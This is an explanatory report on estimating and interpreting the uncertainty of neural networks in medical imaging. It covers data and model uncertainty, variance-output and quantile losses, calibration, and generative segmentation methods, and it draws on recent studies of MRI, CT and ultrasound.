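# Measuring and explaining the uncertainty of neural networks, with medical imaging as the example

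## What an uncertainty estimate is and what it is used for

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how far a model's answer may be from the truth. In medical imaging, the models are mostly neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from fitting a very large set of adjustable numbers to example scans. They sort scans by disease, outline tumours, or sharpen coarse scans. Most return only one answer per scan. Adding an uncertainty estimate lets a radiologist, or a later step of the analysis, treat an unreliable result differently from a reliable one.

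On FLAIR, a type of MRI scan, small areas of damage in the white matter of an older person's brain show up as bright spots. Hospitals usually record FLAIR in thick slices to save time, and software can then fill in the detail between the slices. Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, tested how this affects the spots. They took sharp scans of 29 people, on which an expert had outlined 2,597 lesions, and blurred them to imitate slices 5 mm thick. Then they sharpened the blurred scans by three methods and ran the same lesion-finding program on every version. With the best method, 38% of the lesions that the program had found on the original scans were gone from the sharpened ones. For 3 mm slices, the loss was 24%. Sharpening still worked better than using the thick slices as they were, but the sharpened image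 looks complete, because ordinary-looking white matter appears where a lesion has vanished.

A voxel is the smallest volume element of a three-dimensional scan. In a scan where healthy tissue has a brightness of about 10 and a lesion about 60, suppose the sharpened image has a value of 10 at one voxel. This single value is a point prediction. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrasts it with a distribution output, which gives the possible values and their probabilities. For this voxel, the distribution might give a 90% probability of a value near 10 and a 10% probability of a value near 60. The most probable value is the same, but the reader now knows that a lesion is possible there. The spread of this predictive distribution is the predictive uncertainty, and calculating it for every voxel gives an uncertainty map, an image that can be laid over the scan. *Pixelwise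 Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) includes such an overlay for an abnormal brain, in which the uncertain regions coincide with the diseased ones. This is a single illustrative example of what people hope to get from these maps.

### Three imaging tasks

Sharpening is a form of image enhancement, where the network outputs another image and must produce a number for every voxel. In classification the output is a category for the whole scan, and in segmentation it is a mask that marks which voxels belong to an organ or lesion. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, used one network for both classification and segmentation. From four kinds of MRI image of a glioma, a common type of brain tumour, it outlines the tumour and predicts its grade and two genetic markers that influence treatment, IDH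 mutation and 1p/19q co-deletion. The researchers trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236. It got the grade wrong in 29% of the test cases with a known grade, IDH mutation wrong in 18%, and 1p/19q co-deletion wrong in 10%. The outline was poor in 17% of cases, meaning it scored 0.70 or less on the Dice scale, where 1 is perfect overlap with the reference outline and 0 is none.

These rates are averages, which can be badly misleading about an individual patient. Of the 230 patients with a known 1p/19q status, 205 had the common form. A program that always answered "common form" would be wrong for every patient with the rare form, yet its overall error rate would be 11%, hardly worse than the network's. An overall error rate of 10% should therefore not reassure a patient with the rare form. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the general point in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty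 in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case.

Classification networks return a probability for each category, but that probability can be wrong. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn of the false assurance that comes from a model 95% confident in an incorrect class. Segmentation output usually conveys even less about uncertainty. According to the survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), traditional methods produce a single mask that doesn't show which parts of the border are doubtful.

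### Weights, likelihood and posterior

Mathematically a network is a function. It takes an input x (the scan) and returns an output f(x, w), where w stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers mentioned above. Training needs N examples for which the right answer y is on record, and a loss, a formula that gives a large number for a bad answer and a small one for a good answer. The computer then adjusts w, step by step, to make the average loss small:

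L(w) = (1/N) Σ loss(f(x_i, w), y_i)

We can treat a network's output as a probability distribution p(y | x, w), which gives the probability of each answer y for scan x if the weights are w. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability this distribution gives to all the training answers together. Many common losses are the negative logarithm of a likelihood, so the training answers are more probable under weights with a smaller loss.

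Ordinary training stops at one set of weights. Other sets would usually have fitted the same examples about as well, and the Bayesian approach keeps them in play. It starts from a prior, p(w), which describes which weights are plausible before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

The result, rescaled so that it sums to one, is the posterior: the probability distribution over the weights after the training data have come in. With few data it is wide, and with many it narrows. The prediction for a new scan is then an average over all the weights, in which each set counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

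p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners approximate it by averaging the predictions of a few networks, or a few dozen, that represent the posterior.

For quantities such as brightness, the usual measure of a distribution's spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or its square root, the standard deviation, which has the same unit as the quantity. For categories, the usual measure is the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each category and the sum runs over all categories. With two categories and logarithms to base 2, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95–5 prediction has 0.29 bits, and a certain prediction has 0 bits.

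### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the textbook division with two questions: will a tossed coin land on heads or tails, and does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili may well put both at 50–50, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while they have no practical way to find out how the coin will land. The averaged prediction hides this difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that it gives heads a probability of one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown.

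Data uncertainty, like the uncertainty of a coin toss, is the spread that would remain if the true relation between input and output were known. Thick scan slices produce a lot of it. Suppose a 5 mm slice at the border of a lesion covers five 1 mm layers, and the scanner records roughly their average intensity. A sharp edge after the first layer (60, 10, 10, 10, 10), a gradual fade (40, 30, 10, 10, 10) and a separate speck in the middle (10, 10, 60, 10, 10) all average 20, so the network receives the same value in each case. More training scans would help the network learn how often each arrangement occurs, but they would not show which one this patient has.

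In segmentation, the same thing appears as disagreement between experts. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) uses a public set of 1,018 chest CT scans on which at least four radiologists each outlined the lung nodules. The radiologists disagreed more about whether a nodule was present than about where its edge was.

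Model uncertainty is the spread in a network's predictions that comes from not knowing the true relation between input and output. For example, if a network learns to sharpen scans using only healthy brains, the training data don't constrain what its weights do with tumour tissue. Many sets of weights that sharpen healthy tissue equally well will therefore produce different pictures of a tumour. This disagreement is model uncertainty, and it shrinks once tumour scans are added to the training set. *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning for Safer Neuroimage Enhancement* (Tanno, Worrall and colleagues, 2019) deliberately creates this situation using diffusion MRI.

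Data uncertainty is also called aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for a die, and model uncertainty is also called epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the distinction to an old dispute over whether a probability is a stable frequency or a degree of belief. Tanno and colleagues call data uncertainty "intrinsic" and use "parameter uncertainty" for the part of model uncertainty that arises because finite training data don't fully determine the weights. Usage varies, so it helps to check how each paper defines its terms. For instance, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use "data uncertainty" for the effect of which training examples happened to be available, which is usually classed as model uncertainty.

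The line between the two also depends on what one measures. Data uncertainty is irreducible only for a given kind of input, and a second measurement can sometimes remove it. Khodakarami and colleagues compared three methods, one of which received a sharp T1-weighted MRI scan in addition to the thick FLAIR slices. It recovered the lesions no better than plain interpolation did. Their explanation is that small lesions often have the same brightness as their surroundings on T1, so the extra scan carried little information about them. Objections to the two-part scheme start from this dependence on context, and Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data".

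### Model bias, the third source

There is a kind of error that neither half of the scheme captures well. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh set of scans. Statisticians have long split the expected squared error of such a procedure into three parts, which Gruber and colleagues set beside the modern terms:

expected squared error = variance of y given x + variance of the prediction + bias²

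The variance of y is data uncertainty. The variance of the prediction across training sets is the part of model uncertainty that more data would remove. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true mean, and all the networks share this error.

Suppose the true brightness at a voxel averages 50 with a standard deviation of 3, and the networks' predictions average 44 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error is 9 + 4 + 36 = 49, a typical error of 7. Counting only the two variances gives 13, a typical error of about 3.6, and leaves out the 36 that comes from the networks predicting 6 too low on average.

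Tanno and colleagues define model bias as error from a model class that is not flexible enough, such as a straight line fitted to a wave. They leave it out because they assume it is small for large neural networks, which can approximate practically any function. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reason in much the same way. Gruber and colleagues reply that the assumption holds only if every relevant feature is available and measured without error, which is not the case in many applications.

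Jiménez and colleagues raise an objection that applies even to a perfectly flexible network. Training normally includes regularisation, techniques that stop a network from memorising its examples, and these can bias every network in the same direction. In an artificial example, they trained several networks on a curve that oscillates sharply in a region with almost no noise. The networks all missed the curve there in a similar way. Because they disagreed little, the estimated model uncertainty was low, and the systematic error was counted as data uncertainty instead. With the numbers above, a network that learns the size of its own errors would estimate a noise variance of roughly 45 when the true figure is 9. The total uncertainty would be about right, but someone who trusted the label would attribute to the scanner an error that came from training.

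Comparing networks does not solve this problem. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that the spread of a model's predictions cannot encode its bias if that spread is calibrated, meaning that it matches later observations. It is more optimistic than Jiménez and colleagues in one respect, arguing that such a model can still be trusted locally.

### What the estimate is for

An uncertainty estimate is worth having only if somebody uses it. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers' tendency to test their methods on a single use. They distinguish five uses for segmentation: finding failures, detecting unfamiliar images, choosing images to label, giving calibrated probabilities, and representing ambiguity where experts disagree. The uses are slightly different in a hospital or a clinical trial, and they do not all require the same kind of uncertainty.

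Flagging likely errors requires the total uncertainty, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether a blurred scan or a gap in the training data caused it. In the glioma study by Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty barely helped with this task. When a wrongly graded tumour and a correctly graded one were compared at random, the wrongly graded one had the higher total uncertainty 78% of the time. The figure was 79% for data uncertainty alone and 70% for model uncertainty alone. For detecting poor outlines, all three figures were 95% or 96%.

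Error bars on a measurement need to reflect the total uncertainty as well, and they need to be calibrated, so that a 90% range contains the true value nine times in ten. Drug trials in multiple sclerosis use total lesion volume as a standard outcome, so the width of that range matters in practice. Bias is the main danger here. On the simulated 5 mm slices, the sharpening method with the extra T1 scan led to a total lesion volume 54% above the expert's, compared with 15% for the original sharp scans. Error bars based only on the disagreement between networks could be narrow even when the estimate is this far off.

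Model uncertainty is the right signal for detecting unfamiliar scans, which may come from another machine or show a disease that the training set lacked. Christensen and colleagues imitated the first case with photographs of the retina, training on images from one camera and treating those from two others as unfamiliar. Data uncertainty is in theory the wrong signal because a scan can be ambiguous without being unusual, such as one that shows a faint nodule but comes from a familiar scanner. A detector that responded to ambiguity would raise frequent false alarms.

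Model uncertainty can also help decide which scans an expert should label next. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling cases with high model uncertainty improved a classifier more than labelling random cases or those with the highest entropy. Adding cases with high data uncertainty did not help. For those cases, it makes more sense to improve the measurement, for example by using thinner slices.

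The last use of an uncertainty estimate is deciding who reads a case. An uncertainty map has a value for every voxel, but scans are sent to a radiologist whole, so the map has to be reduced to one number per scan. Kahl and colleagues regard this step as crucial and neglected. In the glioma study, the quality of the outline was closely related to the average uncertainty inside the predicted tumour but had almost no relation to the average over the whole brain.

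The decision to pass a case to a human also depends on the total uncertainty, because it depends on how likely the network is to be wrong. The next step depends on the kind of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who must decide at once, but they consider the distinction useful when a decision can wait. A radiologist who has read hundreds of glioma scans can probably settle a case that is uncertain because the training set contained no tumours. But if a thick slice has averaged a lesion away, the radiologist sees the same blurred image as the network, and a second scan with thinner slices would help more than a second reader.

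## Training a network to predict the size of its own errors

Data uncertainty is the easier of the two kinds to learn, because every training set contains examples of it. When several thick slices look the same to a network but come from different sharp scans, their training answers differ, and the network can learn by how much. To report this for a quantity such as brightness, the network needs a second output. Valdenegro-Toro describes the usual two-headed design. A shared body turns the scan into a list of features, from which one small head computes a mean μ(x) and another computes a variance σ²(x). Together they define a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, for the answer y. A model whose predicted noise level varies with the input is called heteroscedastic. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trace the design back to Nix and Weigend, who published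 it in 1994.

### A loss that needs no error labels

The training set has a correct brightness for every voxel but no correct variance. The likelihood gets around this problem. Under the network's Gaussian, the probability density of the recorded answer is

p(y | x) = exp(−(y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x)) / √(2πσ²(x))

Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives the loss:

L = ½ [log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / σ²(x)]

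A larger variance makes the fraction smaller but the logarithm larger. If the predicted brightness is off by 2, the squared error is 4. With σ² = 1, the loss is ½(0 + 4) = 2.0. With σ² = 4, it falls to ½(1.39 + 1) ≈ 1.19. It then rises again, to 1.51 at σ² = 16 and 2.32 at σ² = 100.

The derivative shows where the minimum lies:

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / 2σ⁴

The loss at a single voxel is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. The network can't predict that error in advance, so it has to give the same σ² to all voxels it can't distinguish. The total loss over those voxels is lowest when σ² is their average squared error. For example, if the errors are +1, −1, +3 and −3, the best σ² is 5. The brightness values used to train the mean therefore also train the variance, and nobody has to label the errors.

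The average squared error includes any bias in the predicted mean, which is why the noise variance in the earlier example was estimated as 45 instead of 9. The variance output therefore measures data uncertainty only to the extent that the predicted mean is accurate.

If σ² is the same fixed constant for all inputs, only the squared error depends on the weights, so training reduces to minimizing the mean squared error. Valdenegro-Toro also gives a version of the loss with absolute errors, log s + |y − μ|/s, which comes from the Laplace distribution. Large errors are more probable under this distribution than under the Gaussian because it has heavier tails. The loss is lowest when s equals the average absolute error.

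A head can output any number, but a variance has to be positive. A common solution is to let the head output log σ² and take the exponential. Another is to pass the head's output a through the softplus function log(1 + eᵃ), which is always positive (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022, *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*). Extreme values can still make training unstable. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) recommends clipping log σ² to a reasonable range.

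### Why hard regions can stay badly fitted

Training changes the mean in proportion to the gradient of the loss:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

Under the mean squared error, the gradient would be μ − y, without the division by σ². Suppose the typical error is 1 in an easy region and 10 in a hard one, and the network has learned to predict the matching variances, 1 and 100. With the squared error, a hard voxel influences the weights ten times as strongly as an easy one. With the Gaussian loss, the hard voxel's gradient is 10/100 = 0.1, so it influences the weights only a tenth as strongly as the easy one.

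This is useful if the region is hard because of noise. A scan spoiled by the patient's movement, or one with a wrong label, then has little influence on what the network learns. *UDF-GMA* (2025), on the clinical assessment of infants' movements, calls this loss attenuation and credits it with making the model more robust to noisy data. It also warns that early in training, when all errors are large, the network may raise σ² everywhere instead of learning from the data, so the method adds a penalty on high values of σ².

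However, a region can also have large errors only because the network hasn't learned it yet. Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this with an easy task, fitting a sine wave with hardly any noise. A network trained with the squared error fitted the wave in about 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian loss the fit was still wrong after ten million. The second network first found the best straight line, and its predicted variance grew to match its errors. When it began to follow the wave at one end, the variance there shrank, which gave those points more weight and the rest even less. By the end, the poorly fitted points affected training as if they were sampled about a hundred times less often than they really were.

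The same researchers saw a similar effect beyond the toy sine wave example, in a dataset about predicting the motion of objects. The network fitted the easy cases closely and assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the others. Those were the most important cases because they were the ones where objects interacted. The equivalent in medical imaging would be a lesion that is rare and hard to reconstruct but not noisy. The diffusion MRI case later in this report covers how the loss affects voxels at the edge of the brain.

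Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, connect the problem to rare labels. They study tasks like estimating age from a photograph, where most training photos show young or middle-aged people. In their example, the standard deviation is about 2 years for a clear photo of a 35-year-old, 5 for a blurred one, and 10 for a clear photo of an 80-year-old. The blur causes data uncertainty. The uncertainty about the 80-year-old comes from a shortage of examples and would shrink with more of them, so by the definitions used here it is model uncertainty, even though it appears in the variance output. Because the errors on rare faces are large, the Gaussian loss gives those faces the weakest learning signal.

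### Remedies for the weighting problem

Seitzer and colleagues multiply the loss of each example by its own predicted variance raised to a power β:

L_β = [σ²ᵝ] · ½ [log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²]

The square brackets around the first factor mean that training treats it as a fixed number, so the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking it. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ²⁻²ᵝ. With β = 0 this is the gradient of the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would under the squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, which divides the error by σ instead of σ². The easy and the hard voxel in the example above then have gradients of equal size (1/1 and 10/10). This β-NLL (negative log-likelihood) loss has spread to medical imaging, where *Patch2Loc* (2025), a method for detecting brain lesions, uses it with β = 0.5.

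The β-NLL loss doesn't always restore accuracy. Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The segmentation ceiling*, trained a network on 7,465 heart ultrasound videos to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that a heartbeat pumps out. They tested it on another 1,277 videos. The network explained 80.3% of the variation between patients when trained with the squared error, but only 75.5% when trained with a variance output and the β-NLL loss. The average error rose from about 4.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

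The resulting uncertainty estimates were only moderately good. The predicted σ had a correlation of 0.29 with the actual size of the error. Intervals of two standard deviations either side of the mean should contain about 95% of the true values, but they contained 74%. Multiplying all the variances by one factor, chosen on separate validation videos, raised this to 93%. The network also predicted larger errors for patients with a low ejection fraction. Such patients are both harder to assess and rare in the dataset, so it isn't clear which kind of uncertainty σ reflects. The researchers consider σ better suited to flagging less reliable predictions in general than to confirming that an individual prediction is reliable.

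Other remedies separate the training of the two outputs more strictly. In Faithful, which *CAAL* (2026) uses as a baseline, the variance head learns from the shared body's features but has no influence on them, so the mean is exactly what it would be without a variance output. Zhou and colleagues also separate the two losses, but they give examples with a large predicted σ extra weight in training the mean, especially if their label is rare. On two face-age datasets and one of protein variants, this did best on two of three error measures for the rarest labels. The risk is noise, because extra weight on uncertain examples helps only if they are hard to learn and not mislabelled. Seitzer and colleagues similarly point out that no single loss suits every task, because the best choice depends on what the uncertain examples are.

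The heads can also output the natural parameters of the Gaussian, μ/σ² and a negative multiple of 1/σ², instead of μ and σ². *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that this stabilises training but can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

Jordahn and colleagues doubt that the weighting is the main problem in practice. They compared the plain Gaussian loss, β-NLL, Faithful and the natural parameters on molecules, face photographs and tables of data. When they trained each network until its mean stopped improving, the four methods predicted about equally well. For age from photographs, the average errors ranged only from 4.86 to 4.90 years. They suspect that earlier users stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, which can be before the mean stops improving. Early stopping can't explain the failure on the sine wave, where ten million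 updates were not enough, but it may explain many of the failures reported for larger networks.

The failure they did find everywhere was that the error bars were far too small on new data. A large network can fit its training answers almost perfectly, including the noise. Once the training errors are close to zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to σ² is positive whatever the variance is, so training keeps pushing the variance towards zero. Often the less certain cases still get the larger variances, and rescaling the variances on held-out data corrects their size. This also happened with the heart videos.

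Their own method avoids the collapse. It trains an ordinary network with the squared error, freezes it, and then fits a simple variance output on examples that the network has not seen. The variance output uses features from all the layers, since the last layers may have discarded information that is useful only for predicting the noise. The method matched or beat the joint methods on most tasks, though β-NLL did better on a dataset of house prices. For one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough to fit the variance output. None of the data were medical, but the method is easy to try because it leaves the original network and its accuracy unchanged.

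Adding a variance output can even improve the predicted mean. *Halo* (2026), a study of forecasting, reports better point forecasts from networks that also estimate the spread. The variance output's effect on accuracy therefore has to be checked for each task, by training a second network with the squared error for comparison.

### Quantile regression

All the methods so far assume a particular shape for the distribution. The voxel in the earlier example has a 90% probability of a brightness near 10 (healthy tissue) and a 10% probability of one near 60 (a lesion), so its mean and standard deviation are both 15. Even with a perfectly trained Gaussian output, the range within two standard deviations of the mean would run from −15 to 45, which includes impossible negative values and leaves out the lesion.

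Quantile regression does without the bell curve. The network learns points on the distribution directly, such as the value q that the true brightness stays below 95% of the time. For a chosen level τ, the pinball loss is

τ (y − q) if y ≥ q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.95, guessing 10 too low gives a loss of 9.5, and guessing 10 too high gives a loss of 0.5. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for every answer below q and reduces it by τ per unit for every answer above q. The two changes balance when a fraction τ of the answers lies below q, which is the definition of the quantile. For our voxel, q = 10 has an average loss of 0.1 × 0.95 × 50 = 4.75, while q = 60 has 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.25. The upper limit therefore moves to 60, and the lower limit, with τ = 0.05, stays at 10. As *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) notes, the two limits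 can lie at different distances from the median.

If the method predicts the lower and upper limits with separate outputs, the lower limit can end up above the upper one. *QUTCC* (2025) reduces this crossing by training a single network that receives τ as an extra input. The paper also points out that the intervals are not guaranteed to contain the truth as often as they should, unless a later correction on held-out data provides that guarantee.

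*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* applied quantile regression to scans in which the machine records only a fraction of the usual measurements and a network fills in the rest. The researchers froze this network and trained two more to estimate how far the true brightness might lie below and above its output. For comparison, they also trained a network to predict the absolute error directly. On brain scans with a quarter of the measurements, the width of the quantile interval correlated at 0.91 with the actual error, compared with 0.69 for the direct prediction.

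The researchers got the 0.91 after blurring the maps to suppress noise in single pixels. Without the blurring it was 0.39, so the map is good at showing the regions where errors occur but much worse for single pixels. The raw intervals were also too narrow and had to be made 1.54 times as wide for these scans, and 1.87 times as wide when the machine recorded a tenth of the measurements.

On knee scans the gap between the methods was larger, 0.80 against 0.24. The smaller training set, 973 knee scans compared with 4,469 brain scans, seems a more likely reason than the one the paper gives, which is the small number of knee scans used to correct the widths. That correction multiplies the whole map by one number, so it can't change a correlation within a scan.

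### What softmax probabilities capture

Classification networks need no extra output, since their ordinary output is already a distribution. The last layer computes a score z for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log of the probability the network gives to the correct category. Suppose 70% of tumours that look a certain way on MRI have a mutation. A network that gives probability p to the mutation has an average loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p) on these tumours, which is lowest at p = 0.7. With enough data, the softmax probabilities therefore approach the true frequencies, which represent the data uncertainty. Similarly, when doctors disagree and a randomly chosen one labels each training image, the probabilities approach the share of doctors who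 would choose each label.

In practice there is rarely enough data. Most images appear only once in the training set, with one label, and the network can come to recognise them individually. The loss is then lowest when the network gives each training label a probability of 1. Suppose a network with two categories already classifies a training scan correctly, with a score difference of 2, which gives a probability of 88%. Doubling all the scores raises this to 98% and lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, although the classification hasn't changed. On a new scan that the network gets wrong with 88% confidence, the same doubling raises its confidence to 98% and the loss from 2.1 to 4.0. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), modern networks are more overconfident than older ones, despite being more accurate, partly because they can overfit the likelihood in this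 way without making more classification errors.

*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) adds that overconfidence is especially likely when training data is limited, as it usually is in medicine. The loss function also affects calibration. Many segmentation networks train on the Dice score, a measure of overlap between outlines, but training with cross-entropy has given better-calibrated probabilities.

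One remedy is label smoothing, which *FedLAS* (2026) describes as moving some of the probability from the correct category to the others in the training labels. If the target is 90% instead of 100%, the network can no longer lower the loss by inflating its scores beyond that point. The evidence for such training-time remedies is mixed. *h-calibration* (2025) lists several negative reports and notes that changing the training often reduces accuracy somewhat. The simplest alternative is temperature scaling, which leaves the training alone and divides all the scores by one number afterwards. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) recommends it for clinical use because it needs only a held-out set.

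Softmax has one advantage over a variance output. Jordahn and colleagues point out that if a network's scores change smoothly, its probabilities must pass through 50% between one category and the other, so the network has to be uncertain near the border. In Gaussian regression, the mean and the variance are separate outputs, so a smooth mean doesn't limit how small the variance can be.

### Why an outline needs more than pixel probabilities

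A segmentation network usually applies softmax to each pixel separately, so the segmentation as a whole can be wrong even when every pixel's probability is correct. Suppose four radiologists look at a spot of 100 pixels in a lung scan. Two outline the whole spot as a nodule, and the other two outline nothing. The correct probability for each pixel is then 50%. If we sample each pixel independently, we get a speckled pattern with about half the pixels filled in, which no radiologist would draw. The chance of getting the complete nodule is about 1 in 10³⁰.

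Measurements based on the outline are also affected. The radiologists' areas are 100, 100, 0 and 0, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. Treating the pixels as independent gives the same mean but a standard deviation of only 5, so the error bar on the nodule's size would be ten times too small.

Disagreements of this kind are typical of LIDC-IDRI, the collection of lung scans mentioned earlier. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers normally take the 15,096 slices that have exactly four outlines, up to three of which can be empty, and crop a small square around the nodule. The dataset is popular because the spread of the four outlines gives a direct, if rough, picture of the data uncertainty. It is rough because the share of the four readers who mark a pixel can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and a nodule that all of them missed would not appear. Because every crop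 contains something that at least one radiologist marked, the data also can't be used to test how a method behaves on the rest of the lung.

To reproduce such disagreement, a model has to generate complete outlines that vary from one run to the next, each appearing with the right frequency. There are several ways to do this.

The Probabilistic U-Net extends the U-Net, the standard segmentation network, which compresses the image step by step and then expands it again to full size. It adds a short list of random numbers, six in Christensen and colleagues' version, drawn from a distribution that a second network computes from the scan. Each draw influences all the pixels together, so one list might lead to a full nodule and the next to an empty outline. During training, a third network receives the scan and one radiologist's outline, and computes a distribution of numbers that would lead to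 that outline. The loss combines the cross-entropy of the result with a term for the difference between the two distributions, which trains the second network to produce similar numbers from the scan alone. PHiSeg is a variant that uses random numbers at several levels of detail.

A stochastic segmentation network predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the scores of all pixels, instead of a single score for each. The distribution includes how the scores covary, so if those within a nodule rise and fall together, a random draw produces either the whole nodule or none of it. An image of 128 × 128 pixels has 16,384 scores, and a full table of their covariances would have about 268 million entries. The network therefore describes the joint variation with a few shared patterns, ten in Christensen and colleagues' version, plus separate noise for each pixel. They train the mean alone for ten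 rounds before adding the variance, which resembles the advice for ordinary regression.

Diffusion models, better known for generating pictures, can also generate an outline by treating it as a picture. During training, the computer adds noise to a radiologist's outline, and the network learns to remove it using the scan as a guide. To produce a new outline, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Different starting noise leads to different outlines.

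### Flow matching

Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Aleatoric Uncertainty Medical Image Segmentation Estimation via Flow Matching*, use flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Diffusion models usually add fresh noise during generation, and the researchers believe this blurs the fine differences between experts. In flow matching, only the starting point is random.

Let ε be an image of pure noise and S an expert's outline, with 1 for nodule and 0 for background. A straight path leads from one to the other as the time t runs from 0 to 1:

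S_t = t S + (1 − t) ε

The velocity along this path is constant, S − ε. For example, if a pixel starts at −0.5 and its value in the outline is 1, its velocity is 1.5, and it reaches 0.1 at t = 0.4. For each training step, the computer picks a slice, one of its outlines at random, some noise and a time. The network receives the scan and the intermediate S_t, and the loss is the squared difference between its estimate of the velocity and the true velocity.

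Early on the path, S_t is mostly noise and could become any of the four outlines, so the best estimate is close to an average of their velocities. Later, S_t resembles one of the outlines and the estimate points toward it. To generate an outline, the model starts from new noise and follows the estimated velocity in steps of 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues also train the network to estimate velocities without the scan in half of the training steps. They then exaggerate the difference that the scan makes to the estimate, which keeps the outlines closer to the anatomy. The uncertainty map shows the variance of each pixel across the generated outlines.

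They trained on 13,508 of the LIDC-IDRI slices and tested on the other 1,588. They also used MRI scans of 150 people with cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat, on which four radiologists had outlined the tumour. The comparison included the Probabilistic U-Net, PHiSeg and a diffusion model called CIMD. With 15 generated outlines per image, the results were:

| Data | Method | Energy distance | Pattern match | Best-match Dice | Mean Dice |
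|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | Probabilistic U-Net | 0.290 | 0.831 | 0.870 | 0.525 |
| Lung CT | PHiSeg | 0.513 | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.577 |
| Lung CT | CIMD | 0.297 | 0.830 | 0.870 | 0.556 |
| Lung CT | Flow matching | 0.292 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.595 |
| Throat MRI | Probabilistic U-Net | 0.227 | 0.607 | 0.856 | 0.740 |
| Throat MRI | PHiSeg | 0.319 | 0.254 | 0.757 | 0.780 |
| Throat MRI | CIMD | 0.235 | 0.742 | 0.849 | 0.783 |
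| Throat MRI | Flow matching | 0.231 | 0.789 | 0.856 | 0.785 |

The energy distance compares the distribution of the generated outlines with that of the experts' outlines and is zero if the two are the same. Lower is better only in this column. The pattern match measures how well the disagreement among the generated outlines matches the disagreement among the experts. The second-to-last column measures the overlap between each generated outline and the expert outline nearest to it, and the last column gives the average overlap over all pairs.

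On the lung data, three of the four methods are nearly tied on everything except the mean Dice. The study reports single figures without error bars, so a lead of 0.004 in the pattern match means little. The mean Dice is also a poor guide to uncertainty, because an outline near the middle overlaps fairly well with everyone's. PHiSeg beat the Probabilistic U-Net on it in both datasets despite producing little variety. The clearest result is the pattern match on the throat scans, where flow matching scored 0.789, diffusion 0.742 and the Probabilistic U-Net 0.607. On the energy distance, where lower is better, the Probabilistic U-Net was still slightly ahead in both datasets, and its lead was larger with only five outlines per lung slice, at 0.353 against 0.409.

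Flow matching is also slow. With the study's integration method, a path of 100 steps takes about 200 velocity estimates, each computed once with the scan and once without. Fifteen outlines therefore need roughly 6,000 runs of the network, while a Probabilistic U-Net needs at most 15. The study did not include a plain softmax network, which Christensen and colleagues later compared with the generative models.

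Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates only data uncertainty. It learns how radiologists disagree about nodules like those in the training set. Given a scan from an unfamiliar machine, or of a disease missing from the training set, it would still generate 15 outlines, which could all match each other and be wrong.

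## Estimating the uncertainty that comes from limited training data

The training set contains no examples of model uncertainty, so a network cannot learn to predict it as it can data uncertainty. Most methods instead estimate model uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well.

Ideally, we would average over the whole posterior, which we can calculate exactly in very simple models. Suppose the only weight is the mean brightness of a tissue, and both the prior and the measurement noise are Gaussian with variance 1. After n measurements, the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 after nine measurements and 0.01 after 99. The uncertainty estimated by the approximations below should also shrink as the data accumulate.

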